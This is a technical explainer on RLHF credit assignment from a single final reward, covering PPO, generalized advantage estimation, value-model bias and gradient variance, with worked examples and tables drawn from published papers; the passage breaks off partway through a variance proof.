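# Credit assignment from a single final reward in RLHF, and the noise and instability of learned value models

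## How RLHF trains a model from one score per answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer, such as summarising a forum post or replying to a customer. People compare answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) was an early application of RLHF to text, and the method became widely known through InstructGPT, the instruction-following model that OpenAI described in 2022.

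The reward model gives each finished answer one score, but the language model wrote that answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training must use that score to determine whether to make each token more or less likely in future. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, describe it as the long delay between an action and its effect on the reward. Classic RLHF handles the delay with another large network, the value model, which predicts the final score from each unfinished answer. The value model takes a lot of compute to run and is hard to train well, and a good deal of recent research is about improving it or doing without it.

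### The training loop

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built InstructGPT in three stages. About 40 contractors first wrote model answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine sampled answers to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts, and these rankings trained the reward model. For each pair of answers to a prompt $x$, with $y_w$ the one the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other, the training loss is

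$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between two scores enters the loss. A difference of 1 means that the model puts the chance of a labeler preferring the first answer at about 73 percent. The zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues simply shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

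The third stage is the reinforcement learning loop. The system draws a prompt, the language model samples an answer, the reward model scores it, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person looks at the answers during this stage. InstructGPT's training used about 256,000 sampled answers in batches of 512. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

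### Text generation as a chain of decisions

Applying reinforcement learning to a language model requires describing writing as a series of decisions. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual description. The language model is the policy $\pi_\theta$, which uses weights $\theta$ to give each possible next token a probability. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, also called the prefix. The action $a_t$ is the next token. The episode ends when the policy produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

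In RLHF, the next state is the current prefix with the new token appended, so the transition is deterministic and all the randomness comes from the policy's choice of tokens. In most other reinforcement learning problems, the environment can respond unpredictably to an action, as when a robot's foot slips. Anyone can also return to an earlier state exactly by feeding the same prefix back into the model, which few other environments allow.

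The problem can also be viewed more coarsely, with the whole answer as a single action. Ouyang and colleagues describe their setup as a "bandit environment", meaning a problem with one decision and one payoff. In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert treats both views as legitimate and notes that PPO with a value model belongs to the token-level one. The choice matters here because the whole-answer view has no intermediate states, so a value model could only predict the value of the prompt.

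In the token-level view, every token has a reward $r_t$, but nearly all of these rewards are zero. The labelers compared finished answers, so the reward model has learned to score only finished answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) states in a footnote that its reward model scores only entire summaries. The implementation therefore places the score $R(x,y)$ on the last token, as a terminal reward. Automatic checks also give a reward only at the end, because a program cannot compare the final answer with the answer key until that answer exists.

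### Return, true value and advantage

The return from position $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of an answer of $T$ tokens:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards. RLHF almost never does. Lambert explains that the score applies to the whole answer, so there is no principled reason to weight early tokens less. With a terminal reward and no discount, the return $G_t$ is the same at every token, so a decisive step in an argument gets the same return as the comma after it.

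To tell them apart, one needs to know what was likely to happen anyway. The true value of a state is the average return if the current policy continued from that state many times:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,]$$

The advantage of a token is how much better that token is, in expected return, than the policy's average choice in the same state. Because the transition is certain, the advantage reduces to a difference between two neighbouring values:

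$$A(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where the value after the last token is zero. Suppose a maths answer earns 1 if correct and 0 otherwise, and that from a certain prefix the policy reaches the correct answer 40 percent of the time. It now writes a token that commits it to a useful substitution, and from the new prefix it succeeds 70 percent of the time. That token has an advantage of 0.3. If the next token is a comma and the chance of success stays at 70 percent, the comma's advantage is zero. Summed over the whole answer, the values in between cancel and leave $R(x,y) - V(x)$, the score the answer received minus the score to expect from the prompt alone. Exact advantages would thus divide that gap among the tokens that caused it.

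### From advantages to a weight update

The policy gradient is the direction in which to move the weights so as to raise the expected return. In its advantage form it reads

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to change the weights to make token $a_t$ more likely. The update moves the weights in that direction when the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative.

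Weighting by the plain return gives the same gradient on average as weighting by the advantage. So does weighting by the return minus a baseline, which is any number that depends on the state but not on the token chosen. These weights differ in how much noise they add to the gradient estimate, and Schulman and colleagues point out that the true advantage brings that noise almost to the lowest possible level. Because the true advantage is unknown, PPO implementations estimate it from the observed reward and the value model's predictions, usually with a formula called generalized advantage estimation (GAE) that blends the two.

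Sampling answers is slow, so trainers like to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO to keep such reuse safe. It tracks the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability when the system sampled it,

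$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. Take a token that had probability 0.10 at sampling time. If its estimated advantage is positive, the objective rewards raising the probability up to 0.12 and is flat beyond that. If the estimate is negative, the push stops at 0.08. When the probability has moved the wrong way, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient stays in force to bring it back. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy earned 0 and the best result 1, the clipped objective averaged 0.82 and the same objective without any limit averaged −0.39.

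Clipping restrains how far one batch can move the policy, but it doesn't correct the direction of the move. If $\hat A_t$ has the wrong sign for a good token, PPO still makes that token less likely, though in small steps. The quality of the update therefore depends on the advantage estimates, which in turn depend on the value model. PPO trains the value model alongside the policy, on the same sampled answers, by minimising the squared error between its prediction $\hat V(s_t)$ and a target such as the observed return $G_t$.

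### The charge for drifting

The reward in RLHF has a second component, which arrives at every token. Following the 2019 and 2020 papers, Ouyang and colleagues charged the policy for moving away from the model it started as, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The charge takes its name, KL penalty, from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With it, the reward for token $t$ becomes

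$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} & t < T \\[2ex] R(x,y) - \beta \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} & t = T \end{cases}$$

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the KL penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where the scores are more trustworthy.

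The coefficient $\beta$ is small: 0.02 for InstructGPT, and 0.05 in the PPO runs of *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which lowered it to 0.0325 for its larger reward models. At 0.02, a token that is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model lowers the reward by about 0.014. A token that is less likely under the policy raises the reward slightly. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the penalty cannot be negative, so it grows with length. A 500-token answer with an average log-ratio of 0.1 per token loses 1.0 in total, which equals the reward gap between two answers when labelers would prefer the higher-scoring one 73 percent of the time. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) warns for this reason that the penalty could keep a model from learning to write long chains of reasoning.

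Each token is also penalized for drift from the reference model, so the reward signal is not quite sparse. These penalties are all zero at the first update, when the policy and reference model are still identical, but after that each token has its own. They measure only drift, so the final score is still the only source of information about whether a token helped the answer. However, they do change what the value model has to predict, which is now the final score minus all the penalties still to come. Lambert reports that many training runs on reasoning tasks have since dropped the penalty, which leaves only the final reward.

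### Two networks that output a number

The reward model and the value model are easy to confuse because both are language models whose last layer outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. In InstructGPT, both had 6 billion parameters, and Ouyang and colleagues initialized the value model with the reward model's weights.

The reward model scores finished answers. Its weights normally stay fixed throughout RL training, so the same answer to the same prompt gets the same score from start to finish. The value model predicts the score from an unfinished answer, and the correct prediction depends on how the current policy would complete it. For example, a prefix that correctly sets up a difficult proof has a low true value if the policy usually gets the algebra wrong. After thousands of updates, the policy may complete the proof most of the time, which raises the true value of the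 same prefix. The value model has to track these changes, and for most prefixes it is trained on only one sampled ending.

The reward model would score a partial answer as if it were complete, so its score would not estimate how good the finished answer is likely to be.

### How DeepSeekMath put the problem

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, raised two objections to this arrangement. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantially to the memory and computation needed. It may also be hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token, since the reward model usually scores only the last token. The report proposed group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model and uses the average score of several answers to the same question as the baseline.

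The objection about size follows directly from the setup. The objection about accuracy was still a conjecture at that point, and *DeepSeekMath* words it as one ("may complicate"). For a fixed policy, the return observed after any prefix equals the true value on average, so even with only a terminal reward, a value model with enough samples and capacity would in principle learn the true value everywhere. Only measurement can show whether it comes close in a real run, where the policy keeps changing and each prefix has few samples. The field moved away from value models before this was settled, and by 2026 Yang and colleagues found that methods without one dominated practice, though they also cite arguments that a value model helps on long tasks.

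### What automatically checked tasks can tell about RLHF

Much of the measurement comes from mathematics and code, where the reward is verifiable because a program can check the result and give, for example, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. This work is relevant to RLHF because the rest of the training setup is the same. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, trained models on school and competition mathematics with a 0-or-1 reward, but kept the standard RLHF setup otherwise, including the zero reward before the last token, the KL penalty and the value model's squared-error loss. If a value model predicts badly under those conditions, an erratic reward model cannot be the cause, since a program assigns the reward.

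Preference scores are noisier than such checks, which could change the result. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and its reward models were about 70 percent accurate at predicting the choices of labelers whose data they had not been trained on. A fixed reward model always gives the same answer the same score, so this noise takes the form of lasting errors that the value model also has to learn to predict.

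The scores also have no upper or lower limit. With a 0-or-1 reward, the true value of a prefix, ignoring the KL penalty, is the probability of success, so a prediction of 1.7 must be wrong. Preference scores are on a log-odds scale with an arbitrary zero, so the range and scale of correct value predictions aren't known in advance, and both can shift as the policy improves.

The expected score probably changes more gradually over an answer when the reward measures preference than when it measures correctness. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the chance of success before and after each step of solutions to competition problems, and most steps changed it little or not at all. In the example they print, a single step settles the outcome. The helpfulness or tone of a reply may well build up over many sentences, each moving the expected score slightly. That could make a value model's task easier,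 because nearby prefixes would have similar values, or harder, because it would have to detect smaller differences. The two kinds of training also differ in answer length. Stiennon and colleagues trained on summaries of under 48 tokens and InstructGPT's answers stopped at about 1,000, while Lambert puts the answers of reasoning models at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or more.

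## Turning one final score into a signal for every token

PPO estimates each token's advantage from the answer's single score and the value model's token-by-token predictions. It combines them using generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a formula that Schulman and colleagues analysed in 2015 on simulated robots. The parameter lambda ($\lambda$, between 0 and 1) sets the relative weight of the predictions and the observed score.

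### A four-step answer

For example, a policy might answer a maths problem in four steps, each treated as one action, and receive a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Starting from the prompt, its chance of success is 0.5. Step 1 restates the problem, which leaves the chance unchanged. Step 2 introduces a useful substitution, which raises it to 0.8. Step 3 contains an algebra error, and the chance falls to 0.4. Step 4 corrects the error and gives the right answer, so the reward is 1.

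The true values before the four steps are therefore 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4. Each step's true advantage is the change in value it brings, which gives 0, +0.3, −0.4 and +0.6. These add up to 0.5, the reward minus the value of the prompt. An ideal signal would reinforce steps 2 and 4, discourage step 3 and leave step 1 unchanged.

### From prediction errors to GAE

The trainer doesn't know the true values, only the value model's predictions $\hat V$. Putting these into the advantage formula gives the one-step prediction error, which reinforcement learning texts call the temporal-difference error:

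$$\delta_t = r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

with $\hat V$ set to zero after the last token. Leaving the KL penalty aside, $r_t$ is zero everywhere except at the end, so every error but the last is simply the change in the prediction. Only the last one compares a prediction with something the trainer observed. If the predictions are exact, each $\delta_t$ equals the true advantage. If they aren't, most of the errors are differences between two guesses.

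To depend less on guesses, the trainer can count more of the observed rewards before falling back on a prediction. The $k$-step estimate does this:

$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = r_t + \dots + r_{t+k-1} + \hat V(s_{t+k}) - \hat V(s_t) = \delta_t + \delta_{t+1} + \dots + \delta_{t+k-1}$$

The value predictions between $s_t$ and $s_{t+k}$ cancel. Using $\hat V(s_{t+k})$ in place of the later rewards is called bootstrapping. When $k$ reaches the end of the answer, no later rewards remain to predict, so the estimate is the observed return minus $\hat V(s_t)$.

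GAE averages the estimates for all $k$, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ at each step. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write out the version for answers of finite length. With $D$ steps remaining,

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=1}^{D} w_k\,\hat A_t^{(k)}, \qquad w_k = \begin{cases} (1-\lambda)\,\lambda^{k-1} & k < D \\ \lambda^{D-1} & k = D \end{cases}$$

The full-length estimate takes whatever weight the others leave over, so the weights sum to one. For step 1 of the example at $\lambda = 0.95$, the four weights are about 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.86. Collecting the terms by prediction error gives a much shorter form:

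$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Software computes this backwards from the last token, using $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda \hat A_{t+1}$.

At $\lambda = 0$ only the token's own prediction error remains. At $\lambda = 1$ all the errors count in full, the predictions after $s_t$ cancel, and the estimate collapses to

$$\hat A_t = R(x,y) - \hat V(s_t)$$

which is the final reward minus the prediction. With a KL penalty, the penalties from token $t$ onwards come off the reward as well. The original formula also contains a discount factor $\gamma$, which multiplies $\lambda$. Schulman and colleagues point out that a discount biases the gradient even when the value function is exact, whereas $\lambda < 1$ does so only when it is inaccurate. Since RLHF doesn't discount, $\lambda$ is the only dial.

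### The example under different estimators

The table applies these formulas to the four-step answer. The group baseline is the average reward of several answers to the same prompt, here 0.5. The exact value model predicts the true values, and the flat one predicts 0.5 at every step.

| Estimator | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (slip) | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True advantage | 0 | +0.30 | −0.40 | +0.60 |
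| Group baseline | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Exact value model, λ = 1 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| Exact value model, λ = 0.95 | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.17 | +0.60 |
| Exact value model, λ = 0 | 0 | +0.30 | −0.40 | +0.60 |
| Flat value model, λ = 1 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Flat value model, λ = 0.95 | +0.43 | +0.45 | +0.48 | +0.50 |
| Flat value model, λ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.50 |

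With an exact value model and $\lambda = 1$, the slip at step 3 still gets a positive signal because this answer recovered. The estimate is the final reward of 1 minus the 0.8 that the model predicted before the slip, or +0.2. From the state after step 3, the policy succeeds 40 percent of the time, which gives this same estimate, and fails 60 percent of the time, which gives −0.8. The average is −0.4, the true advantage. So at $\lambda = 1$ the signal is reliable only when averaged over many samples.

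Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.95 hardly helps in an answer this short. The estimate for step 3 is $-0.4 + 0.6\lambda$, which is negative only when $\lambda$ is below two thirds. At $\lambda = 0$, every step gets its true advantage from a single sample, but only if the value model is exact.

At $\lambda = 1$, the flat model, which predicts the same value throughout an answer, gives the same advantages as the group baseline, so training a second network adds nothing over a plain average. At $\lambda = 0$, only the last step gets credit, because that is the only step where the prediction is compared with an observed reward. This matters in practice because the predictions of real value models often vary too little within an answer.

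Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, state the underlying relation. At $\lambda = 1$, the gap between the estimates for two neighbouring tokens is exactly the change in the prediction:

$$\hat A_t - \hat A_{t+1} = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

In the third row of the table, the estimate for step 3 is 0.4 lower than the estimate for step 4, which matches step 3's true advantage of −0.4. The observed reward sets the overall level of the signal within an answer, but the ranking of tokens depends only on the value model. If the model predicts a rise where the true value falls, the ranking reverses. When $\lambda < 1$, the gap also depends on later estimates, and Wang and colleagues show that $(1-\lambda)\hat A_{t+1}$ is subtracted from it.

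### When a wrong value model biases the gradient

Every trained value model makes errors. Some only add noise that averages out over more samples. Others bias the gradient, so the average update points in the wrong direction no matter how many answers the trainer samples.

Schulman and colleagues give a sufficient condition for an estimate to add no bias. It must be possible to write it as $\hat A_t = \hat Q_t - b_t$, where

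- $\hat Q_t$ may depend on everything that happens later, but for each state and token it must average to the true expected return after that token.
- $b_t$ may depend only on what was already fixed before the policy chose the token.

The term $b_t$ is a baseline. It drops out because the probabilities of all possible tokens sum to one, as the short proof that Lambert also uses makes clear:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

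At $\lambda = 1$ the estimate has this form, with the final reward as $\hat Q_t$ and the prediction $\hat V(s_t)$ as $b_t$. The value model can be wrong by any amount without biasing the gradient, as long as its prediction depends only on the state. For example, predicting 17 for every prefix would make the gradient much noisier but would not bias it.

Suppose that at step 3 of the example the policy has two options. It makes the slip with probability 0.2, which leads to a value of 0.4, and does the algebra correctly with probability 0.8, which leads to a value of 0.9. The probability-weighted average is 0.8, the value before step 3. With an exact value model at $\lambda = 1$, the advantage estimates average −0.4 for the slip and +0.1 for the correct step. With the flat model they average −0.1 and +0.4. Both are too high by 0.3, but the slip's estimate is still 0.5 lower than the correct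 step's. Since raising one option's probability must lower the other's, only that difference affects the average gradient, so the flat model still gets the average gradient right.

When $\lambda$ is 0, both options get an advantage of zero because the flat model predicts 0.5 after either one, so the policy learns nothing at step 3. If the model instead predicts 0.9 after the slip, perhaps because the text still reads fluently, and 0.7 after the correct step, the slip's advantage is 0.2 higher than the correct step's. Training then makes the slip more common, and a larger batch only makes the policy move in that direction more reliably.

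A little algebra covers the cases in between. Let $e_t = \hat V(s_t) - V(s_t)$ be the value model's error at each state. Then

$$\hat A_t = \hat A_t^{\text{exact}} \;-\; e_t \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}e_{t+k}$$

where $\hat A_t^{\text{exact}}$ is what GAE would give with the true values. That first term averages to the true advantage at every $\lambda$, because the advantages of later tokens average zero under the policy's own choices. The error $e_t$ belongs to the current state and drops out like any baseline. The remaining sum contains the errors at later states, and which states come later depends on the token chosen. This sum is the source of the bias. It vanishes when $\lambda = 1$ or when the later predictions are exact.

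When $\lambda < 1$, even a constant error in the value model can do harm, because answers differ in length. Suppose the model's predictions are all 0.2 too high and $\lambda = 0.95$. The estimate for a token is then about 0.08 too high if the answer ends 10 tokens later, and about 0.20 too high if it ends 100 tokens later. Training therefore favors longer answers when the predictions are uniformly too high, and shorter ones when they are uniformly too low.

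The guarantee at $\lambda = 1$ holds only if the predictions come from the value model as it was before it trained on the answers being scored. Schulman and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the value function first fits the batch perfectly, so every prediction error is zero and the gradient is zero too. The guarantee also covers only the plain policy gradient, computed for the policy that wrote the answers. PPO departs from that setting by clipping and by taking repeated steps on one batch, regardless of the value model.

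Wei and colleagues note that the condition still allows a value model to use information hidden from the policy, such as a reference solution, as long as that information is independent of the chosen token given the state. A solution fixed before the answer begins meets this requirement.

Wei and colleagues also measured the bias directly, on a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. They closely approximated the true gradient using about two million sampled trajectories, then compared the average direction of PPO's estimates with it. As training went on, the estimates that bootstrapped most heavily pointed further from the true gradient, while those that bootstrapped lightly drifted less. The mechanism is the same in language models, but these policies were tiny networks in a control task, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over.

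### The claim that any value function is safe

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) make an argument in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that appears to contradict this. Their method, VC-PPO, uses one $\lambda$ to compute the policy's advantages (0.95, for instance) and another to compute the value model's training targets (1.0). To justify using two different values, they set out to prove that using an arbitrary value function in the policy gradient adds no bias, whatever the $\lambda$.

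The proof that the value function has no effect on the average gradient works only at $\lambda = 1$. It rewrites the GAE estimate as a weighted average of $k$-step returns, minus $\hat V(s_t)$, and then drops $\hat V(s_t)$, which is valid because that term is a baseline. But by the paper's definition, every $k$-step return that stops before the end contains a prediction for a later state, $\hat V(s_{t+k})$. These predictions depend on the token chosen, and they remain in the last line of the proof. At $\lambda = 1$ they disappear because the shorter returns all have zero weight.

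The flat model is a counterexample. At $\lambda = 0$, step 3 has only its one-step return, which is 0.5 after both the slip and the correct algebra. The average gradient at that step is therefore zero, when it should make the slip less likely. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) disagrees with VC-PPO's proof and says that below $\lambda = 1$, value errors bias the advantage unless the predictions are right at every state the policy visits.

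One could still defend the narrower claim that training the value model with a different $\lambda$ from the policy's creates no new kind of bias, because only the size of the remaining prediction errors matters, however they arose. If targets computed at $\lambda = 1$ make the value model more accurate, the policy's gradient also becomes less biased. That is a sound reason to use separate $\lambda$ values for the two. The benchmark gains that Yuan and colleagues report for VC-PPO don't depend on the proof.

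### How the final reward fades with distance

When the only reward comes at the end, it enters GAE only through the last prediction error. That error has weight $\lambda^{T-t}$ in the estimate for token $t$, which shrinks exponentially with the distance to the end. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight is about 0.006 for a token 100 places from the end. At $\lambda = 0.99$ and 1,000 places, it is about 0.00004. As a rule of thumb, an estimate covers about the next $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens, which is 20 tokens at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99.

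The usual setting came from tasks where such a short window was enough. Yuan and colleagues trace the RLHF default of 0.95 to robotics simulations and Atari games, whose rewards accumulate throughout an episode. In the walking experiments of Schulman and colleagues, the robot earned a reward at every timestep, which lasted a hundredth of a second. The best results on a two-legged walker came from $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99, and a window of 25 or 100 timesteps always contained many observed rewards. In a language model's answer, the same window usually contains none. This matters more for longer answers. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the final score still has a weight of about 9 percent for the first token of a 48-token summary, but its weight for the first token of a 1,000-token reply is practically zero.

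Fading does no harm if the value model is accurate. Schulman and colleagues explain why by describing GAE as reward shaping, which adds the change in some function of the state to the reward at each step. When that function is the true value, the shaped rewards are the true advantages. Each token's shaped reward then includes its full average effect, and later shaped rewards average zero, so cutting them off removes only noise. In the four-step example, an exact value model at $\lambda = 0$ gives the final reward no weight in steps 1 to 3 but still credits those steps perfectly.

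A flat value model adds no intermediate signal to make up for the faded reward. In a 1,000-token answer at $\lambda = 0.99$, a final reward 0.5 above the prediction adds only about 0.00002 to the first token's advantage. The policy therefore learns almost nothing from the outcome about the early part of the answer, where it often chooses its approach.

The KL penalty makes this worse in RLHF, because a token's own penalty enters its prediction error at full weight. In InstructGPT, a token twice as likely as under the reference model incurs a penalty of only 0.014. But a thousand tokens from the end, with a flat value model and $\lambda = 0.99$, that penalty is roughly 300 times the contribution of a final score 1.0 above the prediction. Training would mostly push early tokens back toward what the reference model would have written.

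### Making lambda depend on answer length

A fixed $\lambda$ treats a 200-token answer and a 20,000-token answer very differently, and a single training batch can contain both. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, a PPO recipe from ByteDance for long mathematical reasoning, let $\lambda$ rise with the length of the answer. The weights $1, \lambda, \lambda^2, \dots$ sum to about $1/(1-\lambda)$. Setting that sum to a fixed multiple $\alpha$ of the answer length $L$ gives

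$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

so the estimate looks ahead by the same fraction of every answer. The weight of the final reward at the first token becomes

$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}\Big)^{L-1} \approx e^{-1/\alpha}$$

which hardly depends on length once answers are long. Wei and colleagues give the general rule: a token with a fraction $f$ of the answer still ahead of it gives the final reward a weight of about $e^{-f/\alpha}$.

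The choice of $\alpha$ makes an enormous difference, and published runs cover a wide range:

| α | λ for 1,000 tokens | λ for 10,000 tokens | Final reward's weight at the first token | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.000000002 | *VAPO* |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.00005 | Wei and colleagues |
| 0.4 | 0.9975 | 0.99975 | 0.08 | Qi and colleagues |
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.9998 | 0.14 | Wei and colleagues |
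| 1.5 | 0.9993 | 0.99993 | 0.51 | Wei and colleagues |

*VAPO* justifies the formula by noting that the final reward fades at $\lambda = 0.95$. Yet with the paper's own setting of 0.05, the first token's weight is about two billionths, so the reward still doesn't directly reach the start of the answer. It does reach more tokens near the end. In a 10,000-token answer, the look-ahead grows from 20 tokens to 500, but the earlier 95 percent of the answer still depends mainly on the value model's predictions. For answers under 400 tokens, the formula at this setting gives a $\lambda$ below 0.95 and so bootstraps more than the default. At 20 tokens or fewer, it gives zero or a negative number, so an implementation has to set a floor. Wei and colleagues used a floor of zero in their control tasks.

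The change still appears to have helped. The full *VAPO* recipe scored 60 on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and removing length-adaptive $\lambda$ lowered the score to 45. The reward was an automatic check of the answer. *VAPO* peaked at 60 to 61 in three repeated runs, so a 15-point gap is unlikely to be chance. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect on long answers from the effect on short ones.

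By the condition above, a perfect value model produces no bias at any $\lambda$. The paper is therefore wrong to include high bias in long answers among the problems that a fixed $\lambda$ causes even with a perfect value model. The argument for adapting $\lambda$ to length depends on the value model being imperfect.

### Choosing lambda in practice

Some large runs set $\lambda$ to 1. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), an open-source project that trained reasoning models with PPO at scale, used $\lambda = 1$ with no discounting, so its advantages were the final reward minus the value model's prediction. *Le Critique* (2026) does the same in all its experiments and advises against lower values when training language models because they introduce bias.

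Qi and colleagues tested the choice of $\lambda$ on a small scale. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve, so a sound method should approach a perfect score. Standard PPO collapsed even at $\lambda = 1$, so removing the bias was not enough to make training stable. When they replaced PPO's clipping rule with one that limits the change in each token's probability, training was stable at $\lambda = 1$, but lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99 made it unstable again.

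After several fixes to the value model's output and targets and to the advantage scaling, $\lambda = 0.99$ became usable and fitted the training problems fastest. However, its accuracy on the AIME 2025 problems, which were not in the training set, peaked early and then declined. Using $\lambda = 1$ avoided this decline but slowed learning. The length-adaptive rule with $\alpha = 0.4$ was the best compromise, since it learned faster than $\lambda = 1$ and lost less accuracy on the AIME problems than $\lambda = 0.99$.

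These results suggest that light bootstrapping can speed up learning once the value model is reasonably good, though the gain over no bootstrapping may be small. In Wei and colleagues' control tasks, PPO with $\lambda = 1$ scored within 0.004 (on a scale from 0 to 1) of PPO with $\alpha = 1.5$ at every batch size.

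## How much noise a final-only reward puts into the gradient

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 stops value errors from biasing the gradient, but it leaves in most of the noise from the final reward. Whether a value model is worth having depends on how large that noise is, how fast it grows with the length of the answer, and how much of it good value predictions could remove.

### One action or many

The plain policy gradient uses no value model at all. For one sampled answer of $T$ tokens it is

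$$\hat g = R(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t, \qquad u_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $u_t$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make token $t$ more likely. A single number, the reward, multiplies the sum of all these directions. If the reward is 1, the update makes every token of the answer more likely, including any mistakes. If it is 0, the answer has no effect. The average over many answers is the true gradient $g$, but one answer can point far away from it. The variance measures how far, as the average squared distance $\mathbb{E}\|\hat g - g\|^2$. Averaging over a batch of $B$ independent answers divides it by $B$.

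It is tempting to think that an answer treated as a thousand separate actions must give a noisier gradient than the same answer treated as one action. The AI researcher Eric Jang said so on a podcast, then withdrew the claim in a correction note. As Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, explains, the many-action version multiplies each $u_t$ by the return from that token onwards. With a terminal reward, that return is $R(x,y)$ at every token, so

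$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\,u_t = R(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t$$

and the two versions are the same estimator. The token-level view can reduce noise only when something else differs between tokens, such as a value model's predictions.

### Linear or quadratic growth

Jang's note keeps one part of the original claim, that in the worst case variance can grow with the square of the answer's length. The variance of a sum of $T$ terms consists of $T$ variances and $T(T-1)/2$ covariances, one for each pair of terms. A 1,000-token answer has 499,500 pairs. If the terms in every pair tended to point the same way, the covariances would dominate, and an answer ten times longer would have about a hundred times the variance.

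For a reward between 0 and 1, this worst case cannot happen. Wei and colleagues prove that the variance grows at most linearly, provided that the average squared length of each token's direction, $\mathbb{E}\|u_t\|^2$, stays below some constant $C$. The proof is short:

1. Given the prefix, $u_t$ averages zero over the policy's choice of token, because the token probabilities always sum to one. The same fact lets a baseline drop out of the gradient.
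2. Take an earlier token $j$. Once the prefix $s_t$ is known, $u_j$ is fixed, so $\mathbb{E}[u_j \cdot u_t] = \mathbb{E}\big[u_j \cdot \mathbb{E}[u_t \mid s_t]\big] = 0$. The directions of different tokens are uncorrelated.
3. The cross terms therefore vanish from the squared length of the sum: $\mathbb{E}\big\|\sum_t u_t\big\|^2 = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\|u_t\|^2 \le CT$.
4. Since $R^2 \le 1$, multiplying by the reward cannot increase this, and $\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) \le \mathbb{E}\big[R^2\,\big\|\sum_t u_t\big\|^2\big] \le CT$.

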